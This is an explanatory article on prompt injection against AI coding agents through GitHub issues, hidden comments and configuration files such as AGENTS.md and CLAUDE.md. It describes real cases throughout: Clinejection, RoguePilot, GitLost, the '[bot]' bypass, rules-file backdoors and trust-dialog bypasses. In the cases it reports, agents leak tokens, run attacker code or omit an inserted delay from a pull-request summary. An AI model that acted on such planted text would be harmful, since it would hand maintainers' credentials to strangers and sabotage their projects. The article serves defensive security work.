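# How AI agents come to trust GitHub issues and configuration files, and how to design agents that are sceptical of them

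## What an AI coding agent reads and how text becomes an instruction

An AI coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program that uses a language model to read files, run commands, edit code and report back to its user. Much of what an agent reads, such as bug reports, documentation, other programmers' code and test output, comes from people other than its user. Some of that text contains instructions, and agents sometimes follow them even though the writer had no right to instruct the agent. A misled agent with enough access can leak a password or plant a flaw in a product.

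Almost anyone can write an issue on GitHub, the website where many programmers store and discuss their code, and an agent comes across that issue while working. A configuration file, by contrast, is stored in the project itself, and the agent's software loads it before the work begins.

### The agent loop

The language model in a coding agent only produces text and can't open a file or run a test itself. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) splits a coding agent into the model, its tools (functions that read a file, write one or run a command) and the *harness*, the ordinary software that runs the loop and carries out the tool calls. The harness also assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives at one step.

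*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README.md, the file that introduces the project. The harness adds this request to the end of a longer text it has already put together, and sends the combined text, called the context, to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a proposal to run a command that prints README.md. The harness runs the command, adds the printed contents to the end of the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. The model then either makes another tool call or writes a closing message to the user. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

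In the notation of Bouras and colleagues, the model reads a context *ctx* and proposes a tool *t* with arguments *a*. The harness executes the call and appends the resulting observation *o* to the context, which becomes *ctx · o*. So a sentence the agent read in a file at step 3 is normally still in the context at step 90.

Before the user types anything, Codex's harness loads the model's context with general instructions, tool definitions, a description of which files and networks the shell tool may reach, the path of the current folder, and an optional block of "user instructions" that it gathers from several places.

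### Roles

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this sequence includes system instructions, the user's questions, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. The only built-in sign of where a passage came from is the tag around it, called its *role*.

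OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models shows what a role looks like in practice. Each message has an opening marker, the name of the role, a marker where the content starts, the content itself, and a closing marker. There are five roles, and when instructions conflict, the model should rank them in this order, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output), tool. Ye and colleagues describe the convention for tool output as one where the model should use it but never obey it.

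Other companies label text differently. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, requires developers to return a tool's result inside a message whose role is *user*. A label on the content block, rather than the message's role, distinguishes the tool's result from the user's own text.

A role records the channel through which text arrived but doesn't identify its author. If an agent fetches an issue by a stranger and then prints a file by the project's founder, both arrive as tool output with the same tag. Text can also change roles. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with something shorter. Bolin explains that an early version of Codex asked the model for a summary and used that assistant message as the new input. A claim from an issue could therefore come back under the assistant's role, which ranks higher than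 the tool role.

There is also the matter of enforcement. The harness writes the tags, but whether the model respects them depends on its training.

### What is on GitHub, and who can write it

A GitHub project lives in a *repository*, and its *maintainers* are the people allowed to change it and accept changes from others. People also discuss the code at length, and AI agents increasingly read those discussions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) sorts these agents by job: triage agents label and sort new issues, review agents comment on proposed changes, CI agents work inside automated jobs with a command shell, and coding agents write the changes themselves.

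| Object | What it is | Who can write it | Whose agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | The project's files and their history | People with write access | The maintainers' agents and, if the project is public, visitors' agents |
| README | The page that introduces the project | The maintainers | Mostly visitors' agents, for instance one that is adding the project's code to another program |
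| Issue | A bug report or a request | By default, anyone with an account | The maintainers' agents |
| Pull request | A proposed change, with a description | By default, anyone with an account | The maintainers' agents |
| Comment | A reply under an issue or pull request | By default, anyone with an account | The maintainers' agents |
| CI workflow | An automated job that GitHub runs when something happens in the project | People with write access | The maintainers' agents, which often run inside such a job |
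| Access token | A credential for reading or changing the project | Nobody; GitHub generates it | The agent in the job can use it |

Nakibly and Babo observe that an attack in a README requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. In an attack through an issue, by contrast, an outsider writes the text and the maintainers' agent reads it, often with the maintainers' privileges. GitHub grants some of those privileges automatically, through a token that it creates at the start of every workflow job and limits to that repository.

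According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone who can read a repository can open an issue there if the project has issues switched on. For a public project, that means anyone with a GitHub account. Since June 2026, a project's administrators have been able to limit new issues to people with write access, as they already could with pull requests (GitHub, *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). A project that does this stops receiving bug reports from most of the people who find bugs, so the restriction seems unlikely to become the norm for open-source software.

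### Indirect prompt injection

The underlying flaw is older than coding agents. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside asked it to translate a sentence from English to French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the translation request and print something silly. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. A day later, the software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

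The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database commands by inserting a visitor's input into a string. A visitor types a fragment of a command where a name should go, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input to the database separately. Willison hoped that language models might get something similar, with separate slots for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how current models work.

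David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the reason more fully in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A database processes commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce a boundary between them. A language model processes all of its input in the same way, by predicting the next token. Role tags, warnings and training only add a distinction between commands and data on top of that process, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully prevented.

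In the GPT-3 experiments, the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a system is likely to retrieve later for someone else. The paper showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page, and it also tested the idea on code-completion tools, using imported code. The victim of this attack is the user, unlike in *jailbreaking*, where users talk a model out of its own restrictions.

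Greshake and colleagues compared reading untrusted text to running untrusted code. The comparison is close to literal for an agent with a shell, though it was slightly strained for a chatbot that can only answer questions.

### Borrowed authority

Computer security had a name for part of this long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in its own folder so that it could keep usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

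Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could refuse that one file name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody might have a legitimate reason to send output to that folder. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its operators and its user, with no way to specify which it was using at a given moment. His solution was the *capability*, a permission for a particular file that the user passes along with the request, so that the compiler never uses its operators' rights to carry out that request.

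A coding agent is in much the same position, because it holds the maintainers' token and a stranger's text can influence how the agent uses it. David C adds that Hardy's kind of deputy was fixable, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". That seems right about the model, but Hardy's remedy didn't depend on making the compiler smarter, so how far the software around a confusable model can prevent misuse remains an open question.

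How much harm this confusion can cause depends on what the agent can access and do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. One of his examples is GitHub's own connector for agents, which supplied all three because it could read public issues, access private repositories and open pull requests. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once.

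This criterion is useful for identifying theft but poor at identifying sabotage. Bouras and colleagues imagine a doctored test that prints an official-looking notice telling the agent to replace a signing key in the source code. If the agent complies and someone accepts the change, the attacker can forge logins. The agent needs no secret and sends nothing out, since untrusted text and permission to edit one file are enough for the attack.

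### Two routes to authority nobody granted

A stranger's text can gain this kind of influence in two ways, and they call for different repairs.

The model can mistake a sentence in an issue for an instruction from the user and act on it, even when the harness that fetched the issue correctly tagged it as tool output.

In the other, the harness presents the text as a command. Many projects contain an *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md, which holds guidance for agents in plain prose. Bouras and colleagues note that harnesses load AGENTS.md automatically, and they class it as untrusted because any contributor to the repository can change it. They class the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. Codex inserts the "user instructions" it gathers with the role of *user*, which gives them the same rank as what the person at the keyboard types.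 If these include a project's instruction file, a model that follows a bad line in it is still treating message roles correctly.

So training a model to honour roles more strictly could reduce its mistakes with GitHub issues without protecting it from a poisoned instruction file. It might even make the agent follow that file more closely. Harnesses can't just stop loading these files, because maintainers write them for agents to follow. The harness still has to establish who wrote the version it loads and whether the user ever agreed to it.

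An attack can also use both routes in turn. Bouras and colleagues mention CurXecute, a flaw in the Cursor code editor. Injected text led the agent to create a configuration file for its tools, and the attacker's code ended up running on the machine.

### An invented bug report

Suppose the maintainers of a small spreadsheet converter run a triage agent. They have told it to confirm new bug reports where it can and to label them. It has a shell and an access token for the repository, and it can post comments.

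A stranger might open a GitHub issue reporting that a project's converter crashes on file names with accents. The stranger asks the agent to run the project's reproduction script and add the label "bug" if it fails, then adds an HTML comment asking the agent to post its access token in a reply. GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* confirms that such comments don't appear on the displayed page, so a maintainer sees only a polite bug report. If the agent receives the raw text, it gets both requests.

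The two requests have the same author and arrive through the same channel under the same role, and no maintainer has approved either. The stranger who wrote them has no authority over the agent. Running the script is still reasonable, because the maintainers asked for bugs to be confirmed, the script is their own, and a wrong label takes seconds to remove. An agent that runs it is doing what the maintainers want and using the issue as information about how to do it. Posting the token does nothing for the task and gives a working credential to anyone who reads the thread. The agent also has all three parts of Willison's trifecta: a secret, a stranger's text and a public place to write.

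An agent that ignored every request in an issue would protect the token, but it would also refuse the script and label requests, which make up most of its job. If it instead follows any request that sounds relevant to its task, an attacker can make the token request sound relevant. Nakibly and Babo found an issue from July 2026, in the project for Google's Gemini CLI agent, with a hidden comment that presented copying a token as a system check.

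An agent also can't tell whether an instruction is legitimate from whether it is hidden. In the same survey, about two thirds of the hidden text addressed to AI agents in issues, pull requests and comments came from projects coordinating their own agents. The token request, meanwhile, would be just as bad if it were visible.

If the stranger instead attached a reproduction script to the issue, replacing the one in the repository, the visible request would read almost the same, but the agent would be running a stranger's code that could access the maintainers' token.

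## GitHub issues: text from strangers, read by agents with privileges

Between May 2025 and August 2026, security researchers showed repeatedly that a stranger could redirect someone else's coding agent by opening a GitHub issue. Their targets included agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub itself. All but one of these attacks were demonstrations. The exception came in February 2026, when somebody used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline, an open-source coding agent.

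### From an issue to a leak

The attacker starts by opening an issue on a public project. Sometimes an agent reads it because a developer has asked the agent to look through the open issues. In many projects, though, a CI workflow starts an agent every time someone opens an issue. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a reprint of a post by the security researcher Aonan Guan, points out that such a workflow lets attackers start the agent themselves, whereas an attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to wait until a victim's agent reads it.

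The issue can enter the agent's context in two ways. A workflow can paste it into the prompt. *PromptPwnd*, a 2025 post by Daelman for the security company Aikido, gives a typical template, in which a line telling the model to analyse an issue is followed by slots that GitHub fills with the title and description. The stranger's text is then part of the maintainers' request and has the same role, so even a model that ranks roles perfectly cannot use the role to tell them apart. The agent can also fetch the issue with a tool, in which case the text arrives as tool output.

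Fetching made little difference to security in Aikido's tests of Claude Code's GitHub Action, a ready-made component for running Claude Code in workflows. Daelman writes that once a project let outsiders start the agent, an attacker could almost always extract a privileged token, even if Claude had fetched the issue itself.

An agent in a CI workflow typically runs in an environment that contains valuable secrets, such as the repository's access token and the model's API key. Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in the file-reading tool of Claude Code's GitHub Action and noted that an attacker who can influence the agent might steer it towards sensitive files on the machine running the job.

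The attacker also has to get the stolen data off that machine. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists two ways a misled agent can leak secrets: uploading them to the web, or writing them into a public issue, pull request or comment. GitHub put a firewall between its own agent product and the internet, which limits the first route. The second is harder to close, because posting comments is a large part of a triage agent's job.

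Aikido's test of Google's Gemini CLI agent shows how few tools an attacker needs. Google used the agent to triage issues in Gemini CLI's own repository. Its workflow put each issue's title and description into environment variables (named values that a program can look up), which stops the shell from running part of a title as a command. But the workflow also inserted those values into the prompt, where the model read them. The agent could run only commands that let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. Aikido ran its test on a private copy of the repository, with test credentials, and its issue led the agent to write those credentials into the issue's description.

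Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido also says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, although it had confirmed a way to exploit only some of the workflows it found.

### Two versions of one issue

The hidden request in the invented bug report could go unnoticed because GitHub stores an issue as plain text and converts it into a web page for display. A maintainer who carefully checks an issue before handing it to an agent sees only the web page, while the agent may read the stored text.

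Orca Security used this gap in an attack called RoguePilot, which it published in February 2026. The attack targeted GitHub Codespaces, which gives developers a workspace in the cloud. When a developer opened a workspace from an issue, GitHub immediately sent the issue's description to Copilot, its AI assistant, as a prompt. The researchers first added a visible line telling Copilot to talk like a pirate, and it did. They also described how an attacker could put instructions in an HTML comment, so that the developer would see only a feature request.

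The rest of the attack used ordinary features. Copilot wasn't supposed to read files outside the project's folder, but the restriction didn't check where links led, so the attacker could prepare a pull request containing a link to a secrets file elsewhere. The editor also fetched certain web addresses automatically, which let the attacker receive the token and use it to change the repository. GitHub patched the flaw after Orca reported it, according to SecurityWeek.

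Guan hid instructions in an issue to attack GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which starts work when somebody assigns it an issue. The displayed text was a short request to debug something. A maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot would also have passed on the hidden instructions, and the pull request Copilot then opened didn't show them either.

Stripping HTML comments before the agent sees an issue would remove this mismatch and seems worth doing. But it wouldn't have helped Cline, because the attacker could put the instructions in an issue's title, where everyone could read them.

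### Private repositories and a public exit

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, one of the earliest detailed accounts of an attack of this kind. It concerns GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services. The server, which Willison gave as an example of the lethal trifecta, works through the user's account.

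The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal projects. They then placed an issue in the public one, claiming that the project was amazing but its author wasn't well known, a pretext Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. To fix this, they asked for a chapter about the author, based on the README files of all the author's repositories.

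The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop, to look at the public project's open issues. Claude read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could read the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

GitHub's server had worked correctly. It returned a genuine issue, and the account had access to the private repositories. The mistake was to let an agent use the whole account's access for a job that concerned one public project. Invariant Labs therefore argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. It proposed that the software around the agent limit it to one repository per session. The company sells a product that enforces such rules, but the logic is easy to check, and the rule would have stopped this leak. It would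 also block legitimate jobs that span two repositories, such as updating a library and the application that depends on it.

Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so the attack also required a user who approved the calls or had turned off approval requests. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that users could avoid the leak by checking carefully, but that the researchers suspected many choose "always allow". When a workflow starts an agent at night, nobody is there to approve its calls.

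Noma Security produced much the same leak in July 2026, this time with no user present, by targeting GitHub Agentic Workflows. In this product, launched earlier that year, maintainers describe an automated job in plain language and an agent carries it out. In *GitLost*, Levi calls the attacker "unauthenticated", but opening an issue requires a GitHub account, so this means someone with no rights in the target organisation.

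SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and description and posted a comment in reply. It could read the organisation's public and private repositories. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a request from the head of sales after a customer meeting. The agent fetched README files from public and private repositories and posted their contents in a public comment.

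GitHub's safeguards blocked some versions of the request, but Noma kept rewording it until one got through. The change that worked was a single ordinary linking word. A safeguard this sensitive to wording offers little protection when an attacker can keep opening issues. The firewall didn't help either, because the data left through a comment that the workflow was supposed to post.

It is less clear how many organisations this exposed. A workflow job's automatic token covers only one repository, so an organisation would have had to give the agent wider access for GitLost to work. Some will have had good reasons, for instance that a bug in one repository often originates in another. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed use of GitLost outside Noma's demonstration as of September.

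The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the researchers considered the flaw impossible to fix in code and that GitHub had not yet documented it. Noma advised narrowing what agents can read and restricting what they can post publicly. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a GitHub filter that can hide text written by people a project doesn't trust, but a triage agent often has to read that text.

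### Clinejection

Cline's maintainers added a triage agent to their repository on 21 December 2025. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* what was wrong with it. The maintainers built the agent with Claude Code's GitHub Action and changed a setting so that any GitHub account could start it. They gave Claude a shell, file-editing tools and web access, and their workflow pasted each issue's title straight into Claude's prompt.

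Khan tested the agent on a copy of the repository, using a personal API key. The test issue's title looked like a tool's error message and said Claude had to install a helper package before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. Installing a package can run a script supplied by the package's author, so the attacker's code would run without Claude seeing it, and any skill at spotting malicious code would not help.

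This alone wouldn't have let an attacker publish a new version of Cline. The maintainers had restricted the triage job's token, and the only other secret the job could reach directly was the key for Anthropic's service. But GitHub lets workflows share a cache of files so they don't have to download the same things each time, and any workflow on a project's main branch can write to it. Cline's nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline, loaded files from this cache. An attacker in control of the triage job could push the genuine files out of the cache, put altered ones in their place and wait for the release job to run them.

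Cline's credentials for publishing nightly releases also worked for ordinary ones. Two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tie a credential to the publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for both kinds of release. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for both.

Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email, and tried several more times to reach the company. After more than five weeks without a real answer, Khan published the details on 9 February. That day, Cline removed the triage workflow and stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache. It also believed it had replaced its credentials. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

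In fact, Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Early on 17 February, someone used the token it had missed to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous version, but the package included a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. It also told Khan that its response time to the first report had been "unacceptable".

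Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service. That fairly describes what happened to users, but the attacker chose what to publish, and could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords from everyone who updated.

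The evidence that the attacker came in through an issue is good but incomplete. Khan found odd failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published earlier. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but does not claim proof. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes more definitely that another bug hunter found Khan's test before Khan had published anything and used it against the triage agent.

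Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. That date fits the release of the rogue package, but the attacker almost certainly stole the token earlier, because Cline removed the triage workflow on the day of Khan's disclosure. If so, removing the workflow came too late to protect the token, and only revoking the token properly would have prevented the rogue release.

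### A name ending in "[bot]"

By default, Claude Code's GitHub Action starts only for people with write access to the repository, which should keep strangers' issues away from the agent. Cline had switched this check off, but RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found a way around it in projects that had left it on.

The check accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]", which marks a GitHub App, a program with its own identity on the site. Anyone can create an app and install it on their own repository, and GitHub then lets that app open issues on any public project. The apparent reasoning behind the check was that apps are trustworthy because a project's administrators choose which ones to install, but the name didn't show that this project's administrators had approved the app.

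Claude Code's action has two modes, and only one of them also checked that the account belonged to a human. In the other, a stranger's app could start the agent and supply the issue it would read. RyotaK wrote an issue description that looked like an error message from a failed attempt to read the issue. Claude tried to recover by following the instructions in it, and copied the job's secrets into the issue, including credentials that an attacker could exchange for write access to the repository. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and, through it, reached every project that used it.

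RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by requiring a human account in both modes. RyotaK published the details in June, after several rounds of work on related problems. The Hacker News (2026) found no public sign that anyone had exploited the flaw against a live target.

A related problem can arise without an app, if an attacker obtains a token that can edit issues but can't change code. Suppose a maintainer opens an issue and asks Claude to deal with it, and the attacker rewrites the text before Claude fetches it. The check still passes because a maintainer opened the issue, but Claude reads the attacker's text. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments that are edited after the workflow starts. In both cases, the software accepted text on the basis of a check on an account.

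Anthropic also stopped the action from posting a public summary of each job by default, because the summary could contain secrets, and removed secrets from the environment of the programs that Claude starts. It paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. But Anthropic's own example of a triage workflow had let anyone start the agent, and many projects copied that setting. RyotaK still advises against using the setting, having reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

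Khan and RyotaK both disguised their instructions as a technical fault that the agent had to deal with before continuing. Aikido's test issue imitated an extra section of GEMINI.md, the instruction file for Gemini CLI, and Noma imitated a colleague. All of these pretexts presented the harmful step as part of the job and didn't depend on openly telling the model to ignore its orders, so they are hard to catch by looking for suspicious phrases.

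### How the vendors replied

The sharpest exchange with vendors followed Guan's "Comment and Control" research. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with helping. In all three attacks, the attacker wrote something on GitHub, an agent read it and ran commands, and the stolen credentials came back through GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server.

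| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | Where the credentials appeared | The vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command, added warnings to the documentation and paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue and its comments | A public comment on the issue | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
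| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | A hidden comment in an issue | A file in a new pull request | Closed the report, reopened it after Guan objected, and paid $500 |

Anthropic told Guan that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This is a candid warning to maintainers not to run the action on strangers' pull requests. But the action is meant to review code for security, and the changes that most need review often come from strangers. Guan also objected to the fix, because blocking one command leaves others that do the same thing, and recommends allowing only the few commands an agent needs.

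Copilot was the best defended of the three. GitHub had added a filter that removed secrets from the agent's shell, a scanner that looked for credentials in the agent's changes, and a firewall. Guan got past all of them. The filter covered only the shell, so other programs on the same machine still held the secrets. The scanner recognised credentials only in their usual format. The firewall had to let the agent reach GitHub, because that's where it delivers its work.

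GitHub first called this a known issue without significant security risk and said it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this attack. In its final answer, as quoted by ThreatCluster, GitHub called the finding a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

The word "architectural" covers two different problems here. One is a language model's failure to separate instructions from data, which GitHub can't fix by changing its infrastructure. The other is the decision to keep credentials on the machine where a misled agent runs commands. GitHub could move them elsewhere, and an attacker using the same hidden comment could then steal much less.

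Vendors can fairly blame some of these failures on the people who configured the agents, such as Cline's maintainers, who let anyone start theirs and gave it shell access. But *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security extracted secrets from the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while the companies' agents ran with default settings. Meged presented the findings at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Witts describes the common cause as failures in how trust passes between the agents' components. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single issue from an untrusted account could compromise a project's automated workflow.

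## Configuration files, and the view that the user decides what to trust

A coding agent is designed to follow a project's configuration files, even if a stranger wrote them, whereas an agent that obeys a stranger's GitHub issue has usually made a mistake. Several coding agents therefore ask the user, usually once per folder, whether they trust the project. If the user says yes, the agent follows the instructions in the project's files.

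### Guidance for the model, settings for the harness

Codex reads an instruction file called AGENTS.md, Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, and editors such as Cursor have their own rules files. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and AGENTS.md now also appears in Anthropic's documentation index. The files mostly hold build commands, naming conventions and notes on where things are. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* suggests adding a line whenever Claude makes the same mistake twice.

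Claude Code loads these files at the start of every session. It joins them into one text, starting with the organisation's file, if there is one, followed by the user's personal file, the project's file and any private notes the user keeps about that project. The project's lines therefore come after the user's personal ones but don't replace them. If a subfolder has its own CLAUDE.md, Claude Code adds it to the context when Claude reads something there. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files, which can import more, up to four steps deep, so someone who checks only the first file may miss part of what the model receives.

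Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that Claude may fail to follow them. But a harness can strongly instruct the model to follow them. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in automated workflows, reports that Claude Code's GitHub Action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. The paper calls this *operator-level* trust, the trust due to whoever set the agent up.

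A project can also contain *executable settings*, which make the harness run a program or change which program it runs.

| What the project contains | What it does | When it takes effect | Does it need the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Gives the model guidance in prose | At the start of a session, or when the agent reads files in a subfolder | Yes |
| Hook | Runs a command at a set point in the agent's work | When the agent reaches that point, for example the start of a session | No |
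| Tool-server definition | Names a program that offers the agent extra tools | When the harness starts the program to find out which tools it has | No |
| Environment variable | Changes how other programs behave, or where the computer looks for them | When a program uses the variable | No |

A well-trained model may refuse to follow a harmful instruction in AGENTS.md, but it can't block a hook, because the harness runs hooks without calling the model.

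Anthropic encourages teams to put a settings file in the repository, so that everyone who copies the project gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. This shared file overrides the user's general settings, but the user can override it with a private file for that project. The shared file's rules that let Claude run commands without asking, and most of its environment variables, take effect only once the user trusts the folder, while rules that forbid something apply at once. This seems sensible, since an attacker gains little from making an agent more cautious.

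### The case for asking the user

Agents need some way to learn a project's real conventions. Isbarov and colleagues present some of the strongest evidence against trusting configuration files, but they still accept that "removing the trust removes the feature," since the files would be pointless if an agent were free to ignore them.

Software projects contained files that run code on a developer's machine long before there were agents. Anyone who builds a downloaded project runs its build script. The developer judges whether the script is malicious before starting the build, and nobody expects the build tool to do so. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) compares AGENTS.md to a Makefile, a common kind of build script. On this view, developers shouldn't open an agent in a project's folder unless they would run its Makefile, and if they would, trusting the agent's settings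 too adds little risk.

The user knows things that the harness can't determine, such as whether a project came from a colleague or is a sample sent by an unknown recruiter, and whether the laptop holds anything worth stealing. The code editor Zed starts every project in a restricted mode so that users can choose "based on their own threat model and risk tolerance". A trust check is also ordinary software, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording a request, which is how Noma Security got past GitHub's safeguards.

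Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a Gemini CLI feature, off by default, that asks users whether they trust a folder. Gemini CLI first scans the folder, lists the commands, tool servers, hooks, skills and changed settings it finds, and flags dangerous ones, such as a setting that turns off the sandbox. This gives users much more information than a yes-or-no question about a folder name. If the user declines, Gemini CLI still works, but it ignores the project's settings and environment files, connects to no tool servers and asks before every tool call. Snowflake's CoCo Desktop goes further and leaves AGENTS.md unread until the user trusts the workspace.

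The argument is convincing for a developer who opens a colleague's project and knows where it came from. But it holds only if users can see what the files contain, nothing runs before they answer, and the files don't change afterwards.

### Files that look harmless

In March 2025, Karliner of the security company Pillar published the Rules File Backdoor, an attack that hides instructions in the rules files that Cursor and GitHub Copilot read as project policy. Isbarov and colleagues explain that the attack uses invisible, zero-width characters and others that change the direction of text, so human reviewers miss the instructions. A developer could read such a file carefully, see a harmless style guide and approve it. Claude Code removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the model sees it, which removes one difference between what people and models read, but this doesn't remove invisible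 characters.

Later that year, Liu and colleagues tested the same route on a larger scale with a framework called AIShellJack. They inserted 314 attacks, covering 70 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods, into rules files from a public collection. Cursor and GitHub Copilot ran the malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, report that the lowest rate was 41%, for attempts to gain lasting access to the machine. Developers copy rules from such collections, much as they copy code from forums. A trust prompt offers little protection here, because the developer chose the file and wants the agent to follow it.

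The file may also not exist yet when the user consents. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a developer asked Codex to change the greeting printed by a tiny program. The program used a library that NVIDIA's researchers had written for the attack. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex's environment, it wrote a new AGENTS.md. Codex followed the new file and inserted a five-minute delay into the program, along with a comment with instructions for any AI summarising the change to leave the delay out. The summary of the resulting pull request didn't mention it.

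OpenAI replied in August 2025 that the attack added no significant risk, because a malicious library can already run any code, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, and it is fair for the developer's machine. But Codex ran in an isolated environment without internet access, where malicious code can do little. The pull request left that environment, carrying the library's change under a summary that matched the developer's request. A reviewer who read the code would still have seen the delay.

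### Running code before the first prompt

A trust prompt works only if the harness shows it before acting on the project's files. Corgea's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-33068, in which Claude Code read the project's permission mode before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. A project could prevent the dialog from appearing by setting the mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic fixed the flaw, and more recent versions of Claude Code also ignore this mode if it comes from a project's files. This protection is more reliable because it doesn't depend on when Claude Code reads the settings.

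Crosley (2026) counted two ways around Claude Code's trust dialog within 37 days and proposed preventing both with a single rule that the harness interpret nothing in a folder until the user trusts that folder. The rule is clear and a programmer can check it, but applied strictly it would also forbid the scan that lets Gemini CLI list a project's hooks and tool servers in its dialog. A harness has to read the files before the user can make an informed choice, so the code that reads them should only display what it finds.

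Even when the order is right, users may not realise how much they allow by saying yes. In *Before the first prompt*, Datadog Security Labs (2026) looked for ways a trusted project could run code without a hook, since hooks had already attracted attention. They found one in Codex and one in Claude Code.

In Codex, a project can define a tool server that runs on the developer's machine. Codex starts the server as soon as the developer opens the trusted project, so the attacker's code runs even if nobody uses the tool. In Claude Code, the researchers changed an environment variable that controls where the computer looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, while it starts up, and the change made it run a program of the same name from inside the project instead. That program then called the real Git, so everything appeared to work normally. Neither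 attack needed the model to respond or the developer to approve a command.

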